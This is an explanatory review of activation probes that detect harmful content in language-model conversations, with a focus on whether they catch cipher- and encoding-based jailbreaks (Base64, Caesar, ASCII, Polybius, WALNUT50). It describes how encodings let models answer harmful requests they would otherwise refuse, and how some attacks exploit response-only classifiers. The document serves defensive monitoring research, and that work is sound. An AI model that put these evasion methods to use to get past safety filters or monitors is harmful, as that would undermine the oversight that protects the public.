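# Activation probes for harmful content, tested on ciphered and encoded jailbreaks

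## Encoded jailbreaks and the idea of reading a model's activations

An activation probe is a small classifier that scores a conversation for harmful content, using numbers the language model has already computed while processing it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google runs such probes on Gemini, its main family of language models, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that uses probes to detect questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

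A user can write a harmful request in Morse code or as a string of numbers, or ask for the answer in that form, and a filter that works on the text may then fail to detect the harmful content. The hope is that a probe that reads the model's activations can still detect it, because the model has to decode the request to answer it.

### Why an encoding helps a jailbreak

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an attempt to get an answer anyway. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a more precise definition. The attacker starts with a prompt P that the model was trained to refuse, submits a modified prompt P′ instead, and succeeds if the reply is an on-topic answer to P. The attack fails if the model refuses or, in effect, if its reply shows that it didn't understand P′. Encoded prompts often fail in the second way because the model can't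 decode them.

An encoding is a rule that rewrites text so that only a reader who applies the rule backwards can recover the meaning. In ASCII, a standard computers use to store letters as numbers, the word "hello" becomes 104 101 108 108 111. A Caesar cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places down the alphabet, so a shift of three turns "hello" into "khoor". Both versions keep all the information in the original word, called the plaintext, and a person with a code table could recover it in a minute, but a filter that searches for "hello" would miss both.

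Claude v1.3, a model from the spring of 2023, refused a question in English but answered the same question in Base64, a standard scheme for writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. Wei and colleagues proposed a likely cause, which they called mismatched generalization, though they didn't claim to have demonstrated it. In their explanation, a model first learns to read Base64 from a large and varied body of text. Safety training comes later and covers much less, probably with few or no examples as unnatural as a request in Base64. The model can then follow the request but has never learned to refuse it. When the researchers tested the parts of the attack separately, encoding the prompt mattered more than asking for an encoded reply, and doing both worked best by a wide margin.

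Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, compared two OpenAI models and found that the one better at understanding encoded text was also less safe when questioned in it. They held conversations with GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo in several encodings and had people check whether the replies made sense. In the Caesar cipher, 94% of GPT-4's replies were natural and relevant, while none of Turbo's were. In ASCII codes, the figures were 100% and 48%. On questions about crime, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers 73% of the time in the Caesar cipher and 68% in ASCII, while Turbo gave them 37% of the time in ASCII. Neither model gave unsafe answers to the same questions in plain English.

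However, when Yuan and colleagues kept the whole conversation in ordinary language and only framed it as a coded one, 71% of GPT-4's answers were still unsafe. Some of the apparent effect of a cipher may therefore come from the framing.

Both studies concern models from 2023, and developers have responded since. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained a separate filter on prompts to block attempts to set up coded communication. Models also refuse more encoded requests themselves. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), four models refused between 91% and 99% of harmful prompts in encoded form. These rates are limited evidence of safety, because one of the four, a Mistral model, refused 91% of harmful prompts when they were encoded but only 38% in plaintext, which looks more like a reaction to odd text than a recognition of harm. Telling the two apart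 requires testing harmless encoded prompts as well. Attackers still use ciphers, which appear in 19 of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). Most of the 28 came from experienced red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it).

A filter outside the model has the same gap, and it is often wider. To judge an encoded message, a separate classifier must first decode it, and developers usually pick a small model to save money. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't hold a conversation in a cipher that GPT-4 handled easily, and a small filter in front of a large model may well have the same problem. Wei and colleagues argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since attackers will otherwise exploit any ability the model has and the mechanism lacks. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025)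 deals with ciphers that hide a message inside text that looks entirely innocent. Such ciphers can get past human reviewers as well as standard content filters.

### Encoded prompts and encoded responses

The encoding may be in the prompt, in the response or in both. A user can ask in plain English for an answer in cipher, or ask in cipher and get plain English back.

A filter may need the prompt to interpret an encoded response. The system that Sharma and colleagues built had one classifier for the prompt and another that judged the response without seeing the prompt. Anthropic's later testing found attacks that exploited this separation. Cunningham and colleagues explain that some of these attacks led the model to write a response whose real meaning depended on substitutions set up in the prompt, so a classifier that saw only the response could not recover it. Other encoded responses, such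 as those in Base64, can be decoded without the prompt. Anthropic's remedy was to judge the response together with its prompt, a unit that the field calls an exchange.

Disguises of this kind also make the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions under two attacks that broke up the request and obfuscated the output. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under the other. The difference between the two results worried them more than the drop did, because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that preserve more of the model's ability.

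Encoded prompts and encoded responses pose different problems for a probe. The model has to decode a prompt that someone else wrote, but it produces an encoded response itself and presumably keeps track of what it is encoding. Good detection in one case is some evidence of good detection in the other but doesn't establish it.

### From text to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. Encoded text tends to break into many more tokens than plain text. Bacon's cipher, which replaces each letter with a longer pattern, makes a text nearly eight times as long in tokens, according to *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025).

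The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list from the one before. These lists, called activations, are typically thousands of numbers long, and there is one for every token at every layer. A layer also mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the activations for the word "culture" differ between a conversation about opera and one about bacteria. The model predicts the next token from the activations at the last layer.

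A probe is a classifier trained on these lists. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results into a single score. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes as a diagnostic tool for image classifiers. They compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a system. Each probe takes a reading at one layer and leaves the network unchanged. In ResNet-50, a well-known image network, a probe near the input misclassified 94% of pictures and one after the last block misclassified 31%, with the error falling at almost every step in between. Each probe can be used to answer a question of the form "is there any information about this factor present in this part of the model?"

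Probes do better at later layers even though a layer can't add information about the input, since everything it computes comes from the layer before. Formally, if Y is computed from X and Z from Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), which means Z contains no more information about X than Y does. Alain and Bengio's explanation is that the network changes the form of the information. They compare a picture of a lion with a hex dump of the raw bytes in the image file. The dump contains at least as much information, but only the picture would help someone who needs to know whether to run. This matters for ciphers because a linear probe is similarly limited to detecting what the network has already put into a convenient form.

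For nearly a decade, probes were mostly a research tool. They are attractive as a safeguard because the guarded model (the one that answers the user) has already done most of the computation they need. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen prompts for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running the system. They assume a simple probe adds 0.1%, a figure they call illustrative because the true one depends on confidential details of the model.

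### The hypothesis

An encoded message is like the hex dump. It contains everything the plaintext contains, but in a form that a simple classifier can't use. A model that answers the message must do something like turning the dump into the picture. The hypothesis is therefore that if a model can decode a message, its activations represent the message's meaning, and a probe can find it there. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) reached this view from experiments with five ciphers, in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. They write that once a model has learned to decode a cipher, its internal representations reliably reflect the recovered meaning.

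If that's right, probes automatically have the parity that Wei and colleagues asked for. A separate classifier has to be as good at reading codes as the model it guards, whereas a probe uses the result of the model's own decoding. If the model can't decode a message, the probe can't detect its meaning, but the model can't give a useful answer to it either.

The first half of the hypothesis seems almost certain, at least for messages that get a relevant and detailed answer, because it's hard to see how a model could give one without representing the question somewhere. The second half is an empirical question, and it could fail in several ways. The meaning might be present in a form that no linear classifier can separate. It might be separable, but with different weights from those a probe learned on plaintext. Or the model might decode a message in scattered pieces, so that no token gets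 a high score even though the whole message is plainly harmful.

*Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) studied the same kind of question for text that a model writes. It applied tools for analysing activations to a model that wrote its reasoning in ROT13, a Caesar cipher with a shift of thirteen. The researchers had to train the model to do this because none of the open models they tried, including Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-R1, would write legible ROT13 on request. Claude 3.5 Haiku did, so which encodings a model can use evidently depends on the model.

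### How to score a detector

A probe gives each exchange a score, and the system flags exchanges that score above a chosen threshold. Suppose a test set has three harmful exchanges, with scores of 2.1, 1.5 and 0.8, and four harmless ones, with scores of 1.0, 0.2, −0.3 and −1.0. A threshold of 0.5 flags all the harmful exchanges and one of the harmless ones. The true-positive rate (TPR), the share of harmful exchanges flagged, is then 100%, and the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless exchanges flagged, is 25%. Raising the threshold to 1.2 lowers the FPR to zero, but the probe then misses the harmful exchange at 0.8, so the TPR drops to 67%.

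To compare probes without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, called the AUROC. It equals the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one, which is 50% for guessing. The seven exchanges make twelve pairs of one harmful and one harmless example. The harmful example scores higher in all but one pair, where it scores 0.8 and the harmless one scores 1.0, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 92%.

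AUROC has a weakness that matters a great deal for this use. Nearly all real traffic is harmless, and at an FPR of 1% a service with a million harmless exchanges a day would raise 10,000 false alarms daily. Developers therefore care about what happens at very low FPRs, and everything below 1% takes up just a hundredth of the horizontal axis. Cunningham and colleagues, in the work on representation re-use, turned to log-space AUROC instead, which covers FPRs from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale. Scaled so that a perfect detector gets 100%, it is

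$$\text{log-space AUROC} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-3}^{-1} \mathrm{TPR}(10^{u})\,du$$

where TPR(f) is the true-positive rate at the threshold that gives an FPR of f. The stretch from 0.1% to 1% now counts as much as the stretch from 1% to 10%. If a probe catches 40% of harmful exchanges throughout the first stretch and 80% throughout the second, it scores 60%. Raise the 40% to 70% and the score goes up to 75%, whereas ordinary AUROC would rise by about a quarter of a percentage point. Guessing earns roughly 2% on this scale, so log-space figures look low to anyone used to the ordinary kind.

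The same detector can score quite differently on the two measures. On plaintext conversations about biology, the probe that He and colleagues built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, had an AUROC of 98.2% and a log-space AUROC of 82.2%.

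## How a probe turns activations into a harm score

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of a token's activations and adds one more learned number, called the bias. The result is the logit z, and a function called the sigmoid, written σ, turns the logit into a probability p:

$$z = w^\top h + b, \qquad p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here h is the activation vector, w the list of weights and b the bias. Suppose a model had only three activations per token, with h = (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), and the probe had weights w = (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and bias b = −0.9. The products of the activations and weights are 0.5, −0.6 and 1.6, which sum to 1.5. Adding the bias gives a logit of 0.6. The sigmoid of 0.6 is about 0.65, so the probe gives a 65% probability that the text is harmful. The arithmetic is the same for real activation vectors, which have thousands of numbers.

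The sigmoid converts a logit of zero to a probability of 50%. It preserves the order of scores, so a probe has the same AUROC on logits as on probabilities.

### Training the weights

The weights come from labelled examples. In their work on representation re-use, Cunningham and colleagues used about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building biological weapons and half of them harmless. They fitted the probe by logistic regression, a standard method that finds the weights with the smallest total loss. For one example with label y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, the loss is

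$$L = -y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

The token above has a loss of 0.44 if the correct label is harmful and 1.04 if it is harmless. The loss grows quickly when the probe is confident and wrong. At p = 0.99, a harmless example has a loss of 4.6.

Training lowers the loss in small steps. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights is (p − y)h, so each step moves the weights towards the activations of harmful examples and away from those of harmless ones. The move is larger when the predicted probability is further from the label. If the example is labelled harmful and the step size is 0.1, one step changes the weights to (1.02, 0.46, 0.87) and the bias to −0.86. This raises the logit from 0.60 to 0.84 and the probability from 65% to 70%.

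A probe has thousands of weights, so it can fit chance patterns in its training set. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. A large weight is then worthwhile only if it reduces the loss by more than it increases the penalty. Before training, they also shifted and rescaled the activations to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Without that step, the effect of the penalty would depend on the scale of the model's activations, because a probe needs smaller weights when the activations are larger.

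The researchers set the penalty strength at 100 for probes that read a single token and at 10,000 for probes trained on the average activation across all the tokens in a prompt. A linear probe gives the same logit whether one averages the activations and then scores them, or scores each token and then averages the scores, so the researchers could train on one vector per prompt and still apply the probe to each token. But single tokens vary much more than averages do, which could cause numerical problems with a weaker penalty.

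The method used to fit a linear probe seems to matter little. In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) compared logistic regression with a support vector machine, which places the boundary to leave the widest possible gap between the two classes. They measured F1, a kind of average of the share of unsafe prompts caught and the share of flags that were correct. On their English benchmarks, the two methods' F1 scores differed by less than 0.02 for all four generative models tested, none of which had more than about three billion parameters. The methods needed only 500 training examples for each benchmark or subject area.

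The labels can be graded scores instead of a plain yes or no. For the probe in Constitutional Classifiers++, Cunningham and colleagues used graded scores from a classifier they had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, and found that yes-or-no labels worked about as well. They trained on roughly a quarter of their data because more examples didn't improve the probe.

A probe's weights fit one model's activations, and further training can change those activations. In four model families, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained a probe for harmful requests on a base model, then applied it unchanged to a chat model and a reasoning model derived from that base. The probe's AUROC stayed about the same, even though the direction separating harmful from harmless requests had turned by up to 35°. This may be partly because a direction that has turned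 by 35° still has 82% of its length along the old one. The result is encouraging for reusing a probe after a model has learned a new cipher, although the chat and reasoning models hadn't been trained to use one.

### One layer or all of them

Kramár and colleagues took activations from a single layer in the middle of Gemini. Ermellino and colleagues chose theirs by testing each layer. At each one, they found the direction that best separates the average safe prompt from the average unsafe prompt, relative to the spread within each group. They then scored 100 held-out prompts along that direction and kept the layer with the highest AUROC. When they compared the chosen layer with all the others, it was always within 1.5 percentage points of the best, so a small error in the choice makes little difference near the best layer.

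The alternative is to join the activations from every layer into one long vector and train a single linear probe on it. Cunningham and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4 for Constitutional Classifiers++. They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, with the threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks got through when the probe used all the layers, and more did whenever it used fewer. Kramár and colleagues list the lack of an all-layer probe as a limitation of their study.

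Using every layer may also help with encoded text. The model has to decode the message before it can represent its meaning, so the meaning may appear at a later layer than it would for plaintext, and a probe that reads only one layer could miss it.

Processing the longer vector takes very little computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, or one multiplication and one addition for each weight. A separate model with four billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about eight billion operations per token.

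### Residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs

"The activations at a layer" can mean several things. Each layer of a typical language model has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms each token's vector separately. The model adds the output of each part to a running total called the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer computes

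$$r' = r + \text{Attn}(r), \qquad r_{\text{next}} = r' + \text{MLP}(r')$$

where r is the residual stream on the way in. A probe can read the running total, or it can read only what attention or the MLP has just added.

Most earlier work used the residual stream, but He and colleagues got better results from MLP and attention outputs. They trained probes on three open models and compared log-space AUROC. On conversations about chemical weapons, MLP outputs scored higher than the residual stream by 12 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 6.6 on Qwen3-8B and 10.9 on Gemma-2-9B. The differences were much smaller in biology, where attention outputs scored best on Llama and Gemma, by 1.5 and 2.4 points over the residual stream, and MLP outputs scored best on Qwen, by 3.6.

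He and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the residual stream consistently underperforms. On Llama in biology, attention outputs led MLP outputs by 3.5 points and the residual stream by only 1.5, so the residual stream beat MLP outputs by about two points. The researchers also compared the three kinds of activation on their test sets and used the best one for each subject, which probably inflates the winners' scores a little. It is safer for developers to try all three for each model and each kind of harm.

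It isn't obvious why the gap in chemistry is so large. These probes read every layer, and subtracting one layer's residual stream from the next layer's gives the sum of what attention and the MLP added in between. A linear probe on the residual stream could therefore learn to use that sum, although it couldn't separate the two parts. Either the separation matters a great deal in chemistry, or the right weights are hard to learn when the same information is stored as a running total.

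### When a linear probe isn't enough

A linear probe's score rises or falls at a constant rate as any one activation increases. Suppose harmful text had either very high or very low values of some activation x, and harmless text had values in between. A single weight on x couldn't separate the two, but a small neural network could, for example by computing ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This sum is zero when x is between −1 and 1 and grows as x moves further outside that range.

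According to He and colleagues, the network in Kramár and colleagues' best probes has two layers and 100 hidden units. Each unit takes its own weighted sum of the activations and applies ReLU, and the second layer combines the 100 results. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes another way to get a more complicated boundary, using up to 16 linear probes at the same layer. Harmless text has to trigger none of them, but each harmful token has to trigger only one, so different probes can specialise in different kinds of harm.

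Published results don't clearly show how much nonlinearity helps. In tests on cyberattack requests, a linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens had a weighted error of 6.2%, compared with 2.6% for the nonlinear probe that Kramár and colleagues selected. But the selected probe also had a better rule for combining token scores. The linear probe missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, and a probe with a nonlinear network but an ordinary attention-weighted average missed 88% of them. Much of the linear probe's poor performance therefore came from how it combined the scores. In chemistry, He and colleagues found the opposite ranking. On Llama, their version of the nonlinear probe reached a log-space AUROC of 70.1%, while a linear probe from Constitutional Classifiers++ reached 78.9%. The combining rules differed there too, so neither comparison isolates the effect of nonlinearity.

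Training a nonlinear probe is also less predictable. Regularised logistic regression has a single best solution, but a small network can settle on different solutions depending on its random starting weights. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes 100 times and kept the run that did best on validation data, which lowered the error by 0.8 percentage points on average. Switching from the typical linear averaging probe to the typical version of the best design lowered it by 3.9 points.

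More flexible probes can also fit patterns unrelated to the property of interest. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a study of how models represent word forms, checks for this by training each probe a second time on random labels and subtracting that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. If a linear probe scores 90% on real labels and 60% on random ones, the difference is 30 points. A neural network probe that scores 92% and 75% has a difference of only 17 points, which suggests that more of its accuracy comes from memorisation. A similar check on harm probes would help show whether the extra flexibility is useful.

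The best argument for nonlinear probes is that linear ones may miss subtle harm. Ermellino and colleagues got F1 scores above 0.9 with linear probes on unsafe requests about finance and law, but no better than about 0.75 on implicit hate speech, which rarely contains obviously hateful words. They suggest that a single direction may not capture such content. But they didn't train a nonlinear probe for comparison, and the small models they used may not represent the content well.

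*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes a polynomial probe whose first-order part is an ordinary linear probe and whose higher-order terms multiply activations together. The system can stop at the linear part for easy inputs and compute more terms for difficult ones, or when the developer is willing to use more compute.

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) goes further than its evidence when it concludes that Llama-3.1-8B stores safety information in linearly separable form. It reports F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks for probes on the model's last layer. Those probes have 12.6 million parameters, while a linear probe on one token at that layer would need about 4,000. The larger probes presumably do more than take a weighted sum, so their accuracy doesn't show that a weighted sum would be enough.

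Ermellino and colleagues claim that the direction they found causally affects the model's decisions. They took prompts that the probe had correctly classified as unsafe, moved the activations in the direction opposite the probe's weight vector, and found that the same probe now classified nearly all of them as safe. But moving the activations by a distance α in that direction lowers the probe's logit by exactly α times the length of the weight vector, so a large enough move flips every prompt, whether or not the model uses that direction. A monitor doesn't depend on the causal claim, since it only needs a direction that correlates with harm.

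### Which token to read

The activations at a token depend on that token and the ones before it. In a prompt, only the last token's activations can reflect the whole request, so some probes read only those. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) does this for social media posts, using logistic regression at each layer without normalisation. But the last token may be a full stop or a stray word, and the model does not necessarily gather information about harm there.

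The suffix probe solves this by adding a question after the conversation. In their work on representation re-use, Cunningham and colleagues used a suffix to ask the model whether the conversation contains information that could enable biological harm. The suffix ends just before the verdict, and the probe reads the activations at its final token. The probe therefore always reads from the same position, after the model has processed both the whole prompt and the question.

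The question includes a warning that harmful content may be buried in other text or replaced with code words, and an instruction for the model to flag content that is suspiciously unintelligible. This wording might help the probe detect a cipher, but it might also produce high scores for any strange text, harmful or not.

A probe can also score every token. This requires no extra text and works while a response is still being written, but it needs a rule for combining the scores. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining them with a running average did about as well as the suffix probe. The suffix probe also uses more computation, about 3% of the guarded model's own by their estimate, and delays the answer because the model has to process the added question first.

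### Retraining the last layer

Representation re-use can also mean retraining the end of the guarded model. Cunningham and colleagues kept the earlier layers unchanged and trained a separate version of the last layer to judge prompts. The classifier and the guarded model share all computation before that layer. The original last layer still writes the answer, so the classifier can't damage the model's normal behaviour.

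The retrained layer uses the same appended question as the suffix probe, but it learns to complete the verdict with "harmful" or "not" instead of producing a logit from a weighted sum. It can also do more than a linear probe because it has its own attention and MLP, which let it gather evidence from across the prompt in ways the guarded model never learned.

Cunningham and colleagues found that retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear improvement over retraining just one, and all these versions did slightly worse than a fully retrained model. On data like the training set, the partly retrained models had much higher losses than fully trained models that did equally well on unfamiliar attacks, so a developer who chose between designs by their loss on familiar data could pick the wrong one. The researchers think the large model's features help the classifier generalise.

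Fine-tuning throughout the model loses the computational saving of a probe. He and colleagues trained a classifier with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and adds small trainable matrices beside them. On Llama-3.1-8B, these matrices had about 90 million parameters, compared with 262,000 for their linear probe. The parameter counts understate the difference in computation. Because the added matrices change the computation at every layer, the classifier can't reuse the guarded model's activations and has to process the whole conversation again.

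## Why detection depends on whether the model can decode the text

He and colleagues tested a probe on encoded requests before and after teaching the guarded model the code. Before the model learned the code, the probe did only a little better than guessing. Afterwards, the probe separated harmful biology requests from harmless ones nearly as well as it did in plaintext, although the researchers hadn't retrained it.

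### The before-and-after experiment

The researchers guarded Llama-3.1-8B with SC-TopK, a linear probe of their own design that gives an exchange a high score only when several stretches of it look harmful. They chose five ciphers that work on individual characters. One replaces each character with its ASCII code. The Polybius cipher puts a shuffled alphabet in a five-by-five grid and replaces each letter with its row and column numbers. Two others only reorder the letters within a word, one by swapping neighbours and the other by a rule based on the Fibonacci numbers. The last, WALNUT50, replaces each letter with another according to a fixed random table.

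For each cipher, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on conversations from LMSYS-Chat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They encoded both the user's messages and the replies, and added lessons on how to encode and decode. Training took 1,000 steps of 32 examples each. It had no separate stage on harmful requests, so the model presumably carried over what it had already learned about harm from plaintext.

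The table gives the AUROC of SC-TopK on each cipher.

| Cipher | "hello" becomes | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII | 104_101_108_108_111 | 61.26% | 97.97% |
| Fibonacci reordering | lleho | 61.95% | 98.78% |
| Polybius | 3214313134 | 61.49% | 97.07% |
| Adjacent swaps | ehllo | 64.17% | 98.94% |
| WALNUT50 | five substituted letters | 61.50% | 98.72% |

On plaintext, the same probe had an AUROC of 99.90%. Its average over the five ciphers was 62.1% before fine-tuning and 98.3% after. Three other probes, which combine token scores differently, scored 57–67% before and 96–99% after.

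The study's abstract gives a slightly better result, an AUROC of "over 98.85%". SC-TopK exceeded that figure on only one cipher, adjacent swaps. A different probe scored exactly 98.85% on the same cipher.

The drop from 99.9% AUROC in plaintext to an average of 98.3% in cipher is also larger than it looks. A random harmful example scores below a random harmless one in about 1 of every 1,000 comparisons in plaintext, compared with about 17 in cipher on average and 29 for Polybius. For the ciphers, He and colleagues report only ordinary AUROC, so it isn't clear how many encoded attacks the probe would catch at an FPR of 1% or 0.1%.

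Still, the design is good because the probe and the ciphers were the same in both conditions, so the improvement must come from the change in the model. The natural explanation is that the model had learned to decode the ciphers. Fine-tuning the model on one cipher and testing the probe on another would check this. If detection improved on the second cipher too, the cause would be something more general, such as the model's familiarity with unusual text. *Trojan-Speak* (2026) supports the decoding explanation, since it also found that probes fail on encoded text the model can't decode and detect harm once the model can decode it.

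### What the test examples leave open

He and colleagues don't say explicitly whether they encoded the harmless test prompts as well as the harmful ones, and the meaning of the scores after fine-tuning depends on this. If they encoded only the harmful prompts, the probe could get a high AUROC by detecting that a prompt was in cipher, without any information about its meaning.

The probe could plausibly have learned to treat obfuscation itself as a sign of harm. Its training set came from Anthropic's work on jailbreaks that scatter a request across a longer text or disguise the answer, so some of the harmful examples were already obfuscated.

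There are two reasons to doubt this explanation. First, He and colleagues write that they applied each cipher to the user's turns and mention no exception for harmless prompts, so they probably encoded both harmful and harmless ones. Second, a probe that only reacted to strange text should also have separated cipher from ordinary English before fine-tuning, but the probe scored only 61–64% then. This second argument isn't conclusive, because fine-tuning might have taught the model to represent "this is a cipher" more clearly.

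The obfuscated training examples may also have legitimately helped the probe. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, a probe trained only on plaintext did poorly on ciphers. He and colleagues' result doesn't show that any probe trained on ordinary conversations will work on a cipher as soon as the model learns it.

The ciphers covered only the user's turns, so the experiment tests encoded prompts. It probably didn't include the model's plaintext replies, because a probe given a harmful reply in plain English would have scored well before fine-tuning. The experiment also doesn't show how well the probe detects harm in replies the model writes in cipher.

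He and colleagues don't name the test set, but the plaintext AUROC of 99.90% suggests that it was the easier of their two biology sets. The easier set combines 7,000 attacks by human red-teamers with 11,000 harmless conversations from WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. The harder set consists of conversations about biology, only some of which break Anthropic's rules. On Llama-3.1-8B, SC-TopK had a log-space AUROC of 96.0% on the easier set and 68.3% on the harder one, both in plaintext. If the encoded harmless prompts were ordinary requests, such as homework questions and recipes, they were easier for the probe to distinguish from attacks than encoded questions from working biologists would have been.

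### Scores above chance on text the model can't read

He et al. describe the scores before fine-tuning as near chance, and conclude that a model that can't interpret a cipher has little useful information in its activations. But all 20 scores, from four probes on five ciphers, were above 50%, and most were around 60%. Either the model could decode a little of the text or the probes were using something other than its meaning.

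Prompt length is a plausible candidate. If a random harmful prompt is longer than a random harmless one 62% of the time, a detector that measured only length would have an AUROC of 62%. No cipher in this experiment would change that figure much, because longer prompts remain longer after encoding. The two reordering ciphers preserve the number of characters, Polybius roughly doubles it, and ASCII multiplies it by about four.

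In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of two classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, using 100 harmful plaintext prompts and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. They then applied the probes, without retraining, to the same prompts in 19 encodings. Neither classifier had been fine-tuned on the encodings.

An ordinary significance test suggested that the probes detected harmful content in 17 of the 19 encodings for Llama Guard and 12 for WildGuard. The test shuffles the labels "harmful" and "harmless" among the prompts many times and checks how often a shuffled set scores as high as the real one. Llama Guard is built on a general language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and WildGuard on another, Mistral-7B. When the researchers asked these base models to restate the encoded text, Llama-3.1-8B failed completely on 12 encodings and Mistral-7B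 on 14. Assuming that a classifier can't decode what its base model can't, at least ten of the apparent detections for Llama Guard and seven for WildGuard were false.

Most of these disappeared when Zhang and colleagues shuffled labels only among prompts of similar length. Shuffling this way preserves any advantage that length gives, so the real labels have to do better than length alone. Only six encodings passed for one classifier and seven for the other. The researchers then required a probe to score clearly higher than it did on the encodings that the base models couldn't decode at all, which left four for each classifier.

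One discarded result came from testing Llama Guard with a Caesar cipher, which the base model couldn't decode at all. The probe had apparently found harmful content in 77 of 100 prompts that the classifier then let through, and the researchers originally built their study around this result.

A second problem was testing on the training prompts in different encodings. A probe that has learned that a particular plaintext prompt is harmful may recognise that prompt when it is encoded, instead of recognising harm in general. When Zhang and colleagues tested on prompts that the probe hadn't trained on, the highest AUROC fell from 98.5% to 84.5%. This problem shouldn't affect He and colleagues' experiment much, since they trained and tested on different datasets. Prompt length could easily explain their result of about 60% before fine-tuning, but not the rise to 98%, because fine-tuning the model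 doesn't change how long the prompts are.

### Other languages as a comparison

A request in Spanish or Hindi is a little like an encoded one, except that the model learned the "code" in its original training. If detection depends on whether the model can decode the text, a probe trained on English should also work in other languages the model has learned, without any fine-tuning.

He and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. They used software to divide their biology data into English and non-English conversations, then trained one probe on English alone and another on a mixture of languages, with the same number of examples for each. The English-only probe had an AUROC of 99.88% on English conversations and 99.66% on non-English ones. Training on the mixture raised the non-English figure only slightly, to 99.74%.

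The loss from English to other languages was about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points from plaintext to cipher after fine-tuning. One likely reason is that the model learned its languages from an enormous amount of text but learned each cipher in 1,000 training steps.

The study groups all non-English conversations together, so good results in common languages could hide a large failure in a rare one. It also uses ordinary AUROC because the researchers wanted to know whether what the probe learned about harm in general carries over, not how the probe performs at very low false positive rates.

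### How well models work in cipher

Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B could restate at least some text in only seven of the 19 encodings that Zhang and colleagues tested. Several of those seven altered the text only slightly, for example by placing invisible characters between the letters.

Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily fix this. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* compared Llama models of several sizes on school science questions, in plaintext and in WALNUT52, which differs from WALNUT50 only in its random table. Larger models had a smaller gap between plaintext and cipher accuracy. The paper concludes that the 8B model reasons too poorly in cipher for this kind of attack, so its main experiments use the 70B model. Even that model couldn't learn to write harmful answers in two more secure ciphers, a simple version of RSA and an autokey cipher.

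He and colleagues' probe got AUROCs of 97–99% on a model that was bad at working in a very similar cipher when other researchers fine-tuned it. The two groups used different fine-tuning recipes, so He and colleagues' models may have been better at it. But detection also plausibly requires less decoding than a useful answer does. A few correctly decoded words can reveal that a message is about growing a pathogen, whereas answering it requires nearly all of the words, in the right order, plus some reasoning.

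Larger models also lose accuracy under obfuscation. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and 49% under another. Guessing gets 25% on these four-option questions, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half. But both attacks also split up the question, so the figures don't isolate the effect of a cipher.

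More recent models lose much less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* measured the share of normal accuracy that Claude models lost, averaged over five sets of science questions and 28 jailbreaks, most of which used ciphers. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1%, while Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7%. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 12.0% on questions that mostly require recalling biology facts and 21.8% on those that need the most reasoning.

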